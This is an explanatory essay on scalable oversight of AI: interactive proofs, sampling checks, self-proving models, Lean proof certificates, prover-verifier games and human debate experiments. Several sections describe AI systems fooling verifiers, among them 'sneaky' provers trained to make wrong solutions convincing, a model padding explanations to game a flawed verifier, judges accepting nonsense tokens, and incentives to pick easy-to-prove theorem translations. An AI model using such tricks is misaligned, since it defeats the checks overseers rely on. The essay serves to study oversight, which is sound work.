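In Li and colleagues' sampling protocol, the opponent does so little that a short program could replace it. Cryptographers have studied since 1985 how much a program can verify when dealing with a single untrusted claimant. That year, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with little time questions a claimant with unlimited computing power. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary written proof to a book, which readers can check but cannot question. The verifier in an interactive proof asks questions picked at random, so that the claimant can't prepare for them.

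### How a random question exposes a false total

Suppose a claimant says that "x or y" is true for all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, when it is true for only three. The verifier first turns the condition into a formula, f(x, y) = x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false. The claim is now that the four values of f add up to 4. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts.

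1. The verifier asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x, which has to be a straight line. The true formula is 1 + x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The claimant needs a total of 4, so it sends 1 + 2x.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in place of x. The claimant's formula gives 75, while the true one gives 38. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at most one of the 101 numbers would have hidden the lie.
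3. The claimant now has to defend the claim that f(37, 0) + f(37, 1) = 75. It sends the formula 37 + y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 75.
4. The verifier picks another random number, 52. The claimant's formula gives 89. The verifier works out f(37, 52) itself, gets 84, and rejects the claim.

A false claim gets through at most 2 times in 101, and replacing 101 with a larger prime can make this as unlikely as the verifier wants. The order of the steps matters. If the claimant had known that the verifier would pick 0 in step 2, it could have sent the same false line without being caught, because 1 + 2x and 1 + x both equal 1 at x = 0.

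This is the sumcheck protocol, which *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) analyses with computer-checked definitions. With a hundred variables, the total has 2^100 terms, but the protocol takes only a hundred rounds and the verifier evaluates f only once. Adi Shamir extended the idea in 1992 to prove that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. One untrusted claimant can therefore convince a verifier of everything that a debate between two perfect players could settle.

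The honest claimant in Shamir's protocol may need an infeasible amount of computation. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later made interactive proofs doubly efficient for low-depth computations, which can mostly run in parallel. In these proofs, the honest claimant does a polynomial amount of work, and the verifier needs close to the time it takes to read the input.

### Why human judgement breaks the method

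Now suppose that x and y are the two binary digits of a paper's number, and f(x, y) is 1 if a person finds a serious flaw in that paper. The claimant says that all four papers are flawed. The protocol runs as before until the last step, where the verifier needs the person's opinion of paper (37, 52), which doesn't exist. The verifier could calculate a value for it from the person's opinions of the four real papers, but if it had those opinions, it could just count the flawed papers. With a hundred digits, the verifier would need 2^100 opinions to calculate the value.

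A proof system *relativises* if it still works when the computation and everyone involved can consult the same black box, such as the human-judgement oracle. Debate relativises because it ends with a real question that a person can answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that Shamir's theorem is false once computations can use a black box, so no new proof could make it relativise.

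In 2025, Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no single-claimant system can check every computation of this kind with much less work than running it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) illustrates the underlying problem with a drug company that claims its molecule passes every one of a long list of laboratory tests. If the results are unrelated to each other, passing 99 tests gives no information about the hundredth. A verifier who runs half of the tests misses a single failure half the time, and no conversation with the company can replace the missing tests. The 2025 theorem holds even if the verifier only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power. It doesn't rule out systems that work on some computations but not all.

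### Checking a random sample of the answers

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues look for such computations because they doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic. Debate needs two AIs of equal ability, a training process that really makes them compete, and one of them telling the truth. The last assumption worries them most, since it depends on refuting a lie being easier than telling one, as Irving and colleagues believe. The zero-sum reward is supposed to make one AI honest, but an honest AI can't always win against obfuscated arguments.

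Their main alternative requires the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The simplest version runs as follows:

1. The claimant carries out the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, which commits it to every entry.
2. The claimant proves that the computation gives the claimed result when it uses the answers on the list. Nobody consults the oracle in this step, so a classical proof works. Chen and colleagues use one that Joe Kilian published in 1992.
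3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The claimant reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.

If at most a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong, the result is still right. If more are wrong, the chance that 2/ε checks all miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), or about 13 percent. For ε = 1 percent, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. With about 300 questions, it would catch at least 95 percent of false claims.

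In the three-level argument with 99 papers per claim, 66 of them supporting, a liar needs at least 17³ = 4,913 wrong answers among the 970,299 at the bottom, or about half a percent, to overturn the conclusion. Checking entries at random takes about 590 human answers to catch the liar 95 percent of the time. The sampling debate takes 191, because Bob skips every paper that Alice says does not support the claim. The single claimant also has to fill in every answer, whereas Alice gives only a small part of them. Li and colleagues show that robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, with equal weight on every answer.

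The theorem gives the honest claimant free access to the oracle. An AI would instead have to predict what people will say, and the verifier rejects the claim after a single mismatch. People also make slips, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. As in the sampling debate, rare mistakes add up over many checks. If mispredictions and slips together affect one answer in 200, an honest claimant passes 200 checks only 37 percent of the time.

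The verifier also needs a full description of the computation before the exchange starts, whereas in debate Alice can propose her own way of breaking a claim down as she goes. Chen and colleagues say that checking an AI on a task nobody knows how to specify step by step is an open problem. Many of the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for are of this kind. They have not yet tested their protocols, and they say it would be useful to find out which realistic tasks are robust.

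### Cheaters with unlimited and limited computing power

The fingerprint in the simplest version is secure only against a claimant with limited computing power. A claimant with unlimited power could find two lists with the same fingerprint and reveal entries from whichever list suited the verifier's question. Cryptographers call a system an *interactive proof* if it resists every possible cheater, and an *argument* if it resists only cheaters that run in polynomial time. An argument relies on some mathematical problem being too hard for the cheater to solve.

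Chen and colleagues also give true proofs for robust computations, but these require more work. They replace the fingerprint with checksums, and the claimant has to prove separately that it worked out the questions correctly. When later questions depend on earlier answers, it has to repeat this for each level of dependence. In the table, which leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, 2^−σ is the chance that a cheater gets through a proof, d is the number of levels, and D is the depth of the computation.

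| What must be true | Secure against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with no question depending on an earlier answer | Any cheater | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, with d levels of dependence | Any cheater | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust | Feasible cheaters | 1/ε | Constant |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Feasible cheaters | 1 | Very few |

The last protocol doesn't need a robust computation, and it works for the same reason that a random number exposed the false total. If the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, the claimant can encode all its questions in one polynomial, G, and all the answers in another, F. It commits to both and proves that the computation gives the claimed result with those questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, asks the claimant for G(u) and F(u), asks the oracle the single question G(u), and checks that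 the reply is F(u). If even one recorded answer is wrong, F differs from the polynomial of true answers, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. For a thousand questions and an oracle of degree 10, they agree at no more than 10,000 points. If the verifier chooses from 2^128 points, a wrong answer goes undetected with a probability below 1 in 10^34.

Any database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind, so the protocol could check an AI's use of a large dataset. But someone has to be able to evaluate the extended database at points that match no real entry, and people can't do this for the same reason they can't judge paper (37, 52). Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a step towards handling oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, which might one day include some kinds of human judgement.

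This protocol depends on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve. That is an ordinary assumption for most uses of cryptography, but here the possible cheater is an AI that may be better at mathematics than the people who chose the problem. If it could solve the problem efficiently, it could pass off false claims as proven.

Chiesa and colleagues get round the impossibility theorem differently, by having whoever answers the questions attach a digital signature to each answer. The claimant then can't alter the answer, and the verifier doesn't have to ask again. This works for every computation, without requiring robustness or an opponent, provided the signer is trustworthy. It can also keep the data confidential. An employer could confirm that a physician's signed judgements support the verdict "fit to work at heights" without seeing any medical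 records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no general method can protect the data in this way without signatures, even if a second AI is added for a debate. But the claimant has to collect a signed answer to every question in the computation, so the method saves the employer's time but not the physician's. It therefore suits questions that someone has already answered, such as laboratory tests on file.

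### Models that prove their own answers

When a task involves no human judgement, the classical methods apply, and developers can train a model to use them. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a *self-proving model* as one that gives an answer and then proves to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a hand-written program with a proven guarantee, unlike a trained verifier, which the model may learn to fool.

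The definition is stricter about rejecting wrong answers than about proving right ones. Soundness covers every question and every possible model, so a wrong answer almost never passes. The model's ability to prove right answers is measured only on average over some range of questions. This suits a user who has to judge a single answer, because high benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether that answer is one of the model's mistakes, but a valid proof does.

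Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The same reasoning applies to other pairs of numbers, so a wrong answer can't pass both checks.

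They trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters in three ways, using pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates proofs that the verifier has accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own proofs and learns only from those that pass, so it can't improve until some of them do. The third method is transcript learning with some intermediate steps of the calculation written out before each proof.

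| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with steps written out | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the condition for honesty to be the better strategy, p is 1 in every row that has proofs, and only c differs. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected almost four in ten correct answers because the model could not prove them. Writing out the steps raised c from 0.61 to 0.97. It also taught the model more than how to copy a procedure, since the model could prove answers for pairs that needed more steps than its training examples showed. Verifier feedback took four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 for the other two methods.

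The experiment covers one piece of school arithmetic, and each new ability would need its own verifier and, with these methods, its own model. Amit and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which developers now use widely to train large language models, implements their feedback method. The training loop is the same, but verifiable rewards often don't provide the same guarantee. When the reward is a set of tests for a computer program, a wrong program can pass all of them, as some did in the study by Wen and colleagues. The guarantee depends on the verifier being sound, which a developer has to prove separately for each task.

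### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics has a verifier that covers almost the whole subject. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language in which people can write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a program checks every step. The part that has to be free of errors, the *kernel*, is small. As de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean*, anyone can also export a proof and check it with independent software. Checking takes about as little effort as it can, since a computer does it without an opponent, a random sample or any human judgement about the steps.

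The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem that formal proof checking solves as a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on. A checker can help people verify a claim even when they know less than the person making it. For example, Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, had small lingering doubts about one of his proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. According to slides published by Lean (2026), the team even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

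AI systems now write machine-checkable proofs. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies each step. In some cases it has solved an open research problem on its own in about 24 hours.

Much AI-written mathematics is still released without a proof that a computer can check. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the Xena Project reported in November that about 45 percent came with checkable code. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. A proof checker would reject a proof containing such an error. In the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, people have to find these errors by reading, unless someone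 formalises the proofs first.

People still need to check some things after a proof passes. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review by the company noze of one release of computer-checked results, describes what to look for. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and it then accepts any result that depends on that proof. Some commands leave part of the checking to larger, less trustworthy software. An author can also add an axiom that assumes what the proof was supposed to show. A simple search finds all of these, and the ten main files in that release contained none.

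No search can establish whether the theorem in the file is the one people meant. The twin prime conjecture states that, however high you count, there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two. If the translation into Lean leaves out "however high you count", it states only that some pair of primes differs by two. The checker then correctly accepts 3 and 5 as a proof. Nothing in the file is false, so only a person who compares the formal statement with the original will notice the omission.

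The risk is greater when the claimant writes the translation, as AxiomProver does. Rewarding a model whenever the checker accepts a proof gives it an incentive to choose translations that are easy to prove. The remedy is for a person to write the formal statement, or at least read it. A theorem's statement may take a few lines when its proof takes thousands, so this is usually much less work than checking the proof, although a short statement can rest on long definitions that need the same care. Outside mathematics, writing the statement is often the hard part. Nobody can yet write "this study has no serious flaw" in Lean without first deciding, case by case, what people would count as a serious flaw.

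## Can models be trained to give answers that weaker models can check?

A proof checker such as Lean works only where someone has written down exactly what counts as a proof. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed having two neural networks learn this instead. A powerful prover and a weaker verifier train together, and the aim is for them to arrive at a kind of proof that the verifier can check and the prover can't fake.

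### Why the verifier should commit first

The game is about yes-or-no questions. The claimant sends one message, and the verifier then gives a probability q that the answer is yes. Each side tries to keep its own penalty small:

Verifier's penalty: −ln q if the true answer is yes, −ln(1 − q) if it is no

Claimant's penalty: −ln q in both cases

The claimant therefore always argues for yes, so its goal matches the other side's when yes is correct and conflicts with it otherwise.

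In one of the experiments, the verifier must decide whether a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares contains a blue plus sign. It can look at only part of the grid, so it depends on the claimant to tell it where to look. A good verifier looks there and says yes only if it sees a blue plus. The claimant's best response is then to point to the plus if there is one. If there isn't, it can only point to the patch that looks most like a plus, which the verifier rejects.

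Whether the two networks should end up with this arrangement depends on which one commits to a strategy first. If the claimant does, and half the answers are yes, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. With informative messages, the verifier might end up at q = 0.9 half the time and q = 0.1 the other half, which gives the claimant an average loss of 1.20. If the claimant always sends the same empty message, the verifier's best estimate is q = 0.5, and the claimant's loss is only 0.69.

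If the claimant and the verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, the honest arrangement is stable. An arrangement in which the claimant sends noise and the verifier ignores it is also stable, because neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

If the verifier commits to a way of checking first, it can count on the claimant to respond as well as possible. If its method is reliable, it will then receive a real proof whenever one exists. Any other method leaves some errors. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided the verifier can carry out such a protocol. The verifier also has to commit before it sees the question. Otherwise its best strategy may be to give the right answer to that one question without learning how to check. Of the eight possible orders of moves, only the two that meet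 both conditions guarantee a good result.

Training a network to anticipate another network's best response takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in alternation. They then froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the claimant further or by searching for messages that the verifier would accept. In the plus-sign task, the verifier still accepted every true claim, and at least 99 percent of the claims it accepted were true. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative claimant accepted every false claim. A verifier can be accurate during training and still have this weakness, because it may have learned to recognise some habit in the claimant's messages instead of checking them.

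### A helpful role and a sneaky one

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test, which used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and school word problems with known answers. Pretraining the claimant took about a thousand times as much computation as pretraining the verifier.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones.

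In the game, a prompt tells the claimant which of two roles to play. The helpful role earns a reward for right answers that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky role for wrong answers that the verifier finds convincing. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture from the original model and all previous rounds.
2. The claimant trains in both roles against this verifier. In the main runs, this continues until the sneaky solutions score as highly as right ones.

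Both models are then reset to their starting weights, and the new solutions are added to the verifier's training data. A trick that worked in one round should therefore fail in the next. In the condition for honesty to be the better strategy, p is the chance of catching a false claim. The first phase raises p, and the second lowers it.

The sneaky solutions became more subtle. An early one adds 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A later one works out how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that mistake.

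The results also depended on the design of the reward. The version closest to the theory, which always ranks a solution that fits its role above one that doesn't, worked poorly. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the styles instead of checking the arithmetic. Their preferred version gives the same penalty to every solution that the verifier rates below average, whatever its role. Under this reward, a small model could tell which role had written a solution almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

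The test of whether people benefited used about 16,000 judgements of solutions, made by 75 contractors under the 45-second limit. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end they judged these as well as the original model's solutions, even though the trained model solved many more problems. This improvement is notable because the game used no human judgements. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue could explain the trend.

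The verifier's size also affected the results. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the claimant's computation made training unstable. A verifier as large as the claimant didn't become more robust, and the claimant's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this happened because a claimant can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

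### Does a checkable answer have to be a worse one?

The model trained with the game was less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at 60 and 80 percent, respectively. The comparison may exaggerate the loss, because the claimant had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having another model write the explanation. This would also keep training pressure off the first model's reasoning. They worry that such pressure could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

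Kim and Lee tried this by training a *solver* only to find correct answers, then freezing it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's work in a form that is easier to check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one. They train the verifier on both kinds of translation.

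Their theorem again has the verifier commit first. It says that the strategies form an equilibrium if and only if three things hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts every faithful translation whose answer is right.
- The verifier rejects every solution whose answer is wrong.

The proof starts from the fact that a perfect verifier incurs no penalty, so a verifier that moves first will choose a strategy that also incurs none. If some wrong solution could still earn a positive score, the sneaky translator would switch to it and the verifier would be penalized. If the faithful translator changed an answer, it would gain by changing it back. Completeness here no longer requires the system to solve every problem, only to make its right answers convincing. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, and experiments are needed to find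 out whether a particular small model can come close to one.

Kim and Lee used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier, again on school word problems.

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

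The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because its prompt contained that answer. The ordinary game may also have done worse than it needed to. Its claimant could not reason before writing the proof, and Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of the gap. Their version of the game also differed from the original in several other ways.

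The larger gap in the evidence concerns legibility. Kim and Lee didn't run tests with people, and they report the verifier's average scores but not how often it accepted right and wrong answers. They observe that the faithful translations became shorter and better structured, but one of their examples suggests that this isn't always an improvement. In it, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator correctly gives the two days' figures as 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two figures and answers 126. The addition is the one step that would show which answer is right, so a reader has to do it to check the faithful version.

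### What questions and extra claimants add

In all these games the verifier only reads, but interactive proofs get much of their power from the verifier's questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares games with different numbers of claimants and messages. The last column of the table shows which problems a verifier with limited time could settle in theory.

| Game | Claimants | Exchange | Class of problems |
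|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | One | One message, then a verdict | NP |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Many messages | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many messages | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | Two, kept apart | Many messages | NEXP |

*NEXP* contains every problem in PSPACE, along with problems whose shortest known proofs are exponentially long. The verifier can check answers to these problems because it can compare what two claimants say when they can't talk to each other, as detectives do when they interview suspects separately. The copies of Alice in the original form of cross-examination served a similar purpose.

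Hammond and Adam-Day also have the players minimise the worst-case error. Machine learning usually minimises the average error, but soundness has to hold for every question. A verifier that always fails on one program in a thousand has an average error of 0.1 percent and a worst-case error of 100 percent. They show that equilibria of the one-message game may no longer correspond to valid proofs once the restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed. If the payoffs depend on the worst case, and the verifier can ask questions and commits to its strategy first, the equilibria again match the valid proof systems, up to a small tolerance. Nobody can compute the worst case over all possible questions, so they suggest adding an adversary that looks for difficult ones. Their experiments used simpler training methods than the theory requires.

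In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points had the same structure. Only the game with one claimant and many messages helped. In that game, the verifier can pick a point in one network and request the matching point in the other, which it can't do without sending messages. This method was harder to learn with two claimants.

The second experiment used GPT-4o as the claimant and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to tell correct Python programs from versions with a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The verifier did better in every game than when trained alone, and the two neural interactive proof games improved accuracy the most, by around 11 percent. The version with two separate claimants also had the fewest programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts.

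These rankings depended partly on the training method. The verifier was trained only on exchanges in which it had guessed right, which worsened its existing tendency to reject too many programs, both in debate and when it worked alone. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true answer during training, the solo verifier became much more accurate, and debate improved particularly in the worst cases. The experiment shows that interaction can help, but not which game is best, and the order of the complexity classes poorly predicts the order of the results.

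### Where do the labels for false proofs come from?

All of these experiments used problems with known answers. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, those answers determine which solutions count as helpful or sneaky and provide the labels that the verifier learns from. Research plans have no such answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would stay legible in subjects without them, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this.

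*ScalePRM* (2025) doesn't need known answers because one model uses its own reasoning to check another's solutions step by step. But the checker has 32 billion parameters and the model that writes the solutions has 14 billion, whereas scalable oversight has to work when the checker is the weaker model.

A verifier also has to reject false proofs that don't resemble its training examples. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky claimants with three different rewards. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the claimant's computation withstood every attack for up to 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth could still be fooled until the fourth round. These figures measure how much effort certain attacks take, but they don't rule out a convincing false proof that a different kind of attack might find quickly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025)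 discusses model judges of mathematics that accept empty symbols or nonsense as correct answers. A claimant trained to write plausible solutions might never try such answers. Extra training examples greatly reduced the problem, but someone had to discover it first. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore allows a model to act as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known limit whatever the claimant does, a condition that trained verifiers don't meet.

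Training with a verifier that has a lasting blind spot can make the claimant worse. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. An exact program could compute which features of the request mattered, so they could measure the true quality of the model's explanations while training it with a flawed verifier. One flawed verifier checked only that the features in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case listing eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact program instead raised the true score to 0.871.

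Other flaws did less damage. Random errors weakened the training signal, and using a language model as the judge did no harm. The dangerous flaws gave credit for something the model could easily do more of. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the kind of failure before training, mainly by measuring how often a verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that missed padding preferred the worse one 21 percent of the time. Training with it lowered the true score in every repeated run, though by varying amounts.

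Another round of a prover-verifier game could correct this flaw by adding padded explanations, labelled as bad, to the verifier's training data. But here the labels came from the exact program. Without such a program, a developer who sees a new style of convincing answer can't tell whether the claimant has become better at proving its answers or at misleading the verifier.

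## Do people judge more accurately after a debate?

Researchers can test whether debate helps human judges by choosing questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges do not. They also need a comparison, missing from the six-pixel experiment, that separates the effect of having an opponent from the effect of hearing from a well-informed speaker.

The usual comparison for debate is *consultancy*, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge talks with one expert, the consultant, who argues for one of two possible answers. The answer is chosen at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. The judge gets an expert's help, but nobody points out the expert's errors. Michael and colleagues intend this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

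The even split keeps trust from passing for good judgement, since a judge who believes everything the consultant says scores only 50 percent. Accuracy then also measures the incentive to be honest. It is the average of c and p, the judge's chances of accepting a true claim and of rejecting a false one, so

**c + p − 1 = 2 × accuracy − 1**

At 50 percent accuracy the formula gives zero, so a claimant gains nothing by being right. The formula also holds for a debate between a right answer and a wrong one, because a judge who picks the right answer accepts one debater's true claim and rejects the other's false one.

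### Judges who can't read the story

Most studies give the debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. The debaters read a short story, while the judge sees only a question about it, two answers, and whatever the debaters write. Debaters can quote the story, and the software highlights genuine quotations, so a debater can choose misleading passages but can't pass off invented ones as real. Because the stories are fiction, judges can't rely on what they already know.

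The earliest results came from Parrish and colleagues, who in 2022 gave human judges arguments of one or two turns about stories from QuALITY. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

Michael and colleagues gave debate a better chance by recruiting skilled debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY, which contains questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone with unlimited time got right. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, so a full round revealed at most about 1.8 percent of an average story. Consultants had twice the space.

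After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's final score was

**log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)**

A judge who stops at the first opportunity, 90 percent sure of an answer, loses 0.15 points if the answer is right and 3.32 if it is wrong. Judges score best on average when they state their real beliefs and stop once another round would probably teach them too little to make up for its penalty.

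The judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, so c + p − 1 is 0.68 for debate and 0.48 for consultancy. The debates were also about a third shorter. The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, and the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52 percent of the consultancies they got wrong. Better debaters would miss less and better consultants would obscure more, so Michael and colleagues expect debate's advantage to grow with the experts' skill. However, they collected data from February to August 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, so the judges' growing experience may have affected the two conditions differently.

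When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage. Michael and colleagues suggest that they had not found the right instructions for GPT-4, or that it was not yet as good as people at arguing and deceiving.

Khan and colleagues (2024) did find instructions that made AI models argue well, and human judges again did better with debate than with consultancy. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael reports that the judge found the truth more often when the debaters were better at winning. With consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive, but Michael cautions that the AI judge in that comparison sided with the consultant about 90 percent of the time. A judge that agreed that often with right and wrong answers alike would score only 50 percent, so the decline may reflect this judge's tendency to agree more than a general danger of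 persuasive consultants. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges had by then reached up to 88 percent accuracy on such reading questions.

### Judges who already know the AI's answer

In practice, supervisors often see an AI's answer before they check it, and they know the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recommend comparing protocols with *open consultancy*, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. This is a harder standard to beat on accuracy, because a judge who always defers to an AI that is right 75 percent of the time will also be right 75 percent of the time.

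Researchers have re-examined an apparent success that Bowman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In that study, people chatted with a language model while answering difficult multiple-choice questions. They did better than either people or the model alone, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that techniques such as cross-examining the model had contributed.

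Recchia and colleagues looked at 399 attempts at questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People did worse in longer conversations with the model, though they should have done better if cross-examination had helped. They sent 4.5 messages on average when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

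People could achieve these gains by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40 percent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, while the model is right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone would score 55 percent and the model alone 70 percent. By following this rule, the person would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82 percent without assessing the model's arguments. This advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

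The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Recchia and colleagues inferred the rule from the length of conversations and did not test people who followed it. People may simply have talked longer about the questions they found hardest. The pattern was absent from Bowman's other task, questions about long stories, where a five-minute limit kept people from reading enough to answer alone. People working with the model still did better than the model alone on that task, so the rule can't explain all of the original result.

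*Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, describes a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They discussed each question with a GPT-3.5 model that got three of the four right when asked directly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate of one turn. Those who read the arguments scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others and 75 percent for the model alone. The main tests found no significant benefit from the arguments.

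The arguments did make people defer less to the model. Someone who started out undecided would typically have ended up about 74 percent confident in the model's answer after reading the arguments, compared with 83 percent without them. People who read the arguments were also more accurate on questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the model's incentives here because the split between right and wrong answers was no longer even. Participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, so p was about 0.38. Their overall accuracy of 71 percent implies that they accepted about 82 percent of the model's right answers, so c was about 0.82 and c + p − 1 was about 0.2. Always deferring to the model would have raised their accuracy to 75 percent but reduced c + p − 1 to zero.

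Even this estimate overstates how well the participants did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced the answer together from them, or did both. Looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that keeps its false story consistent.

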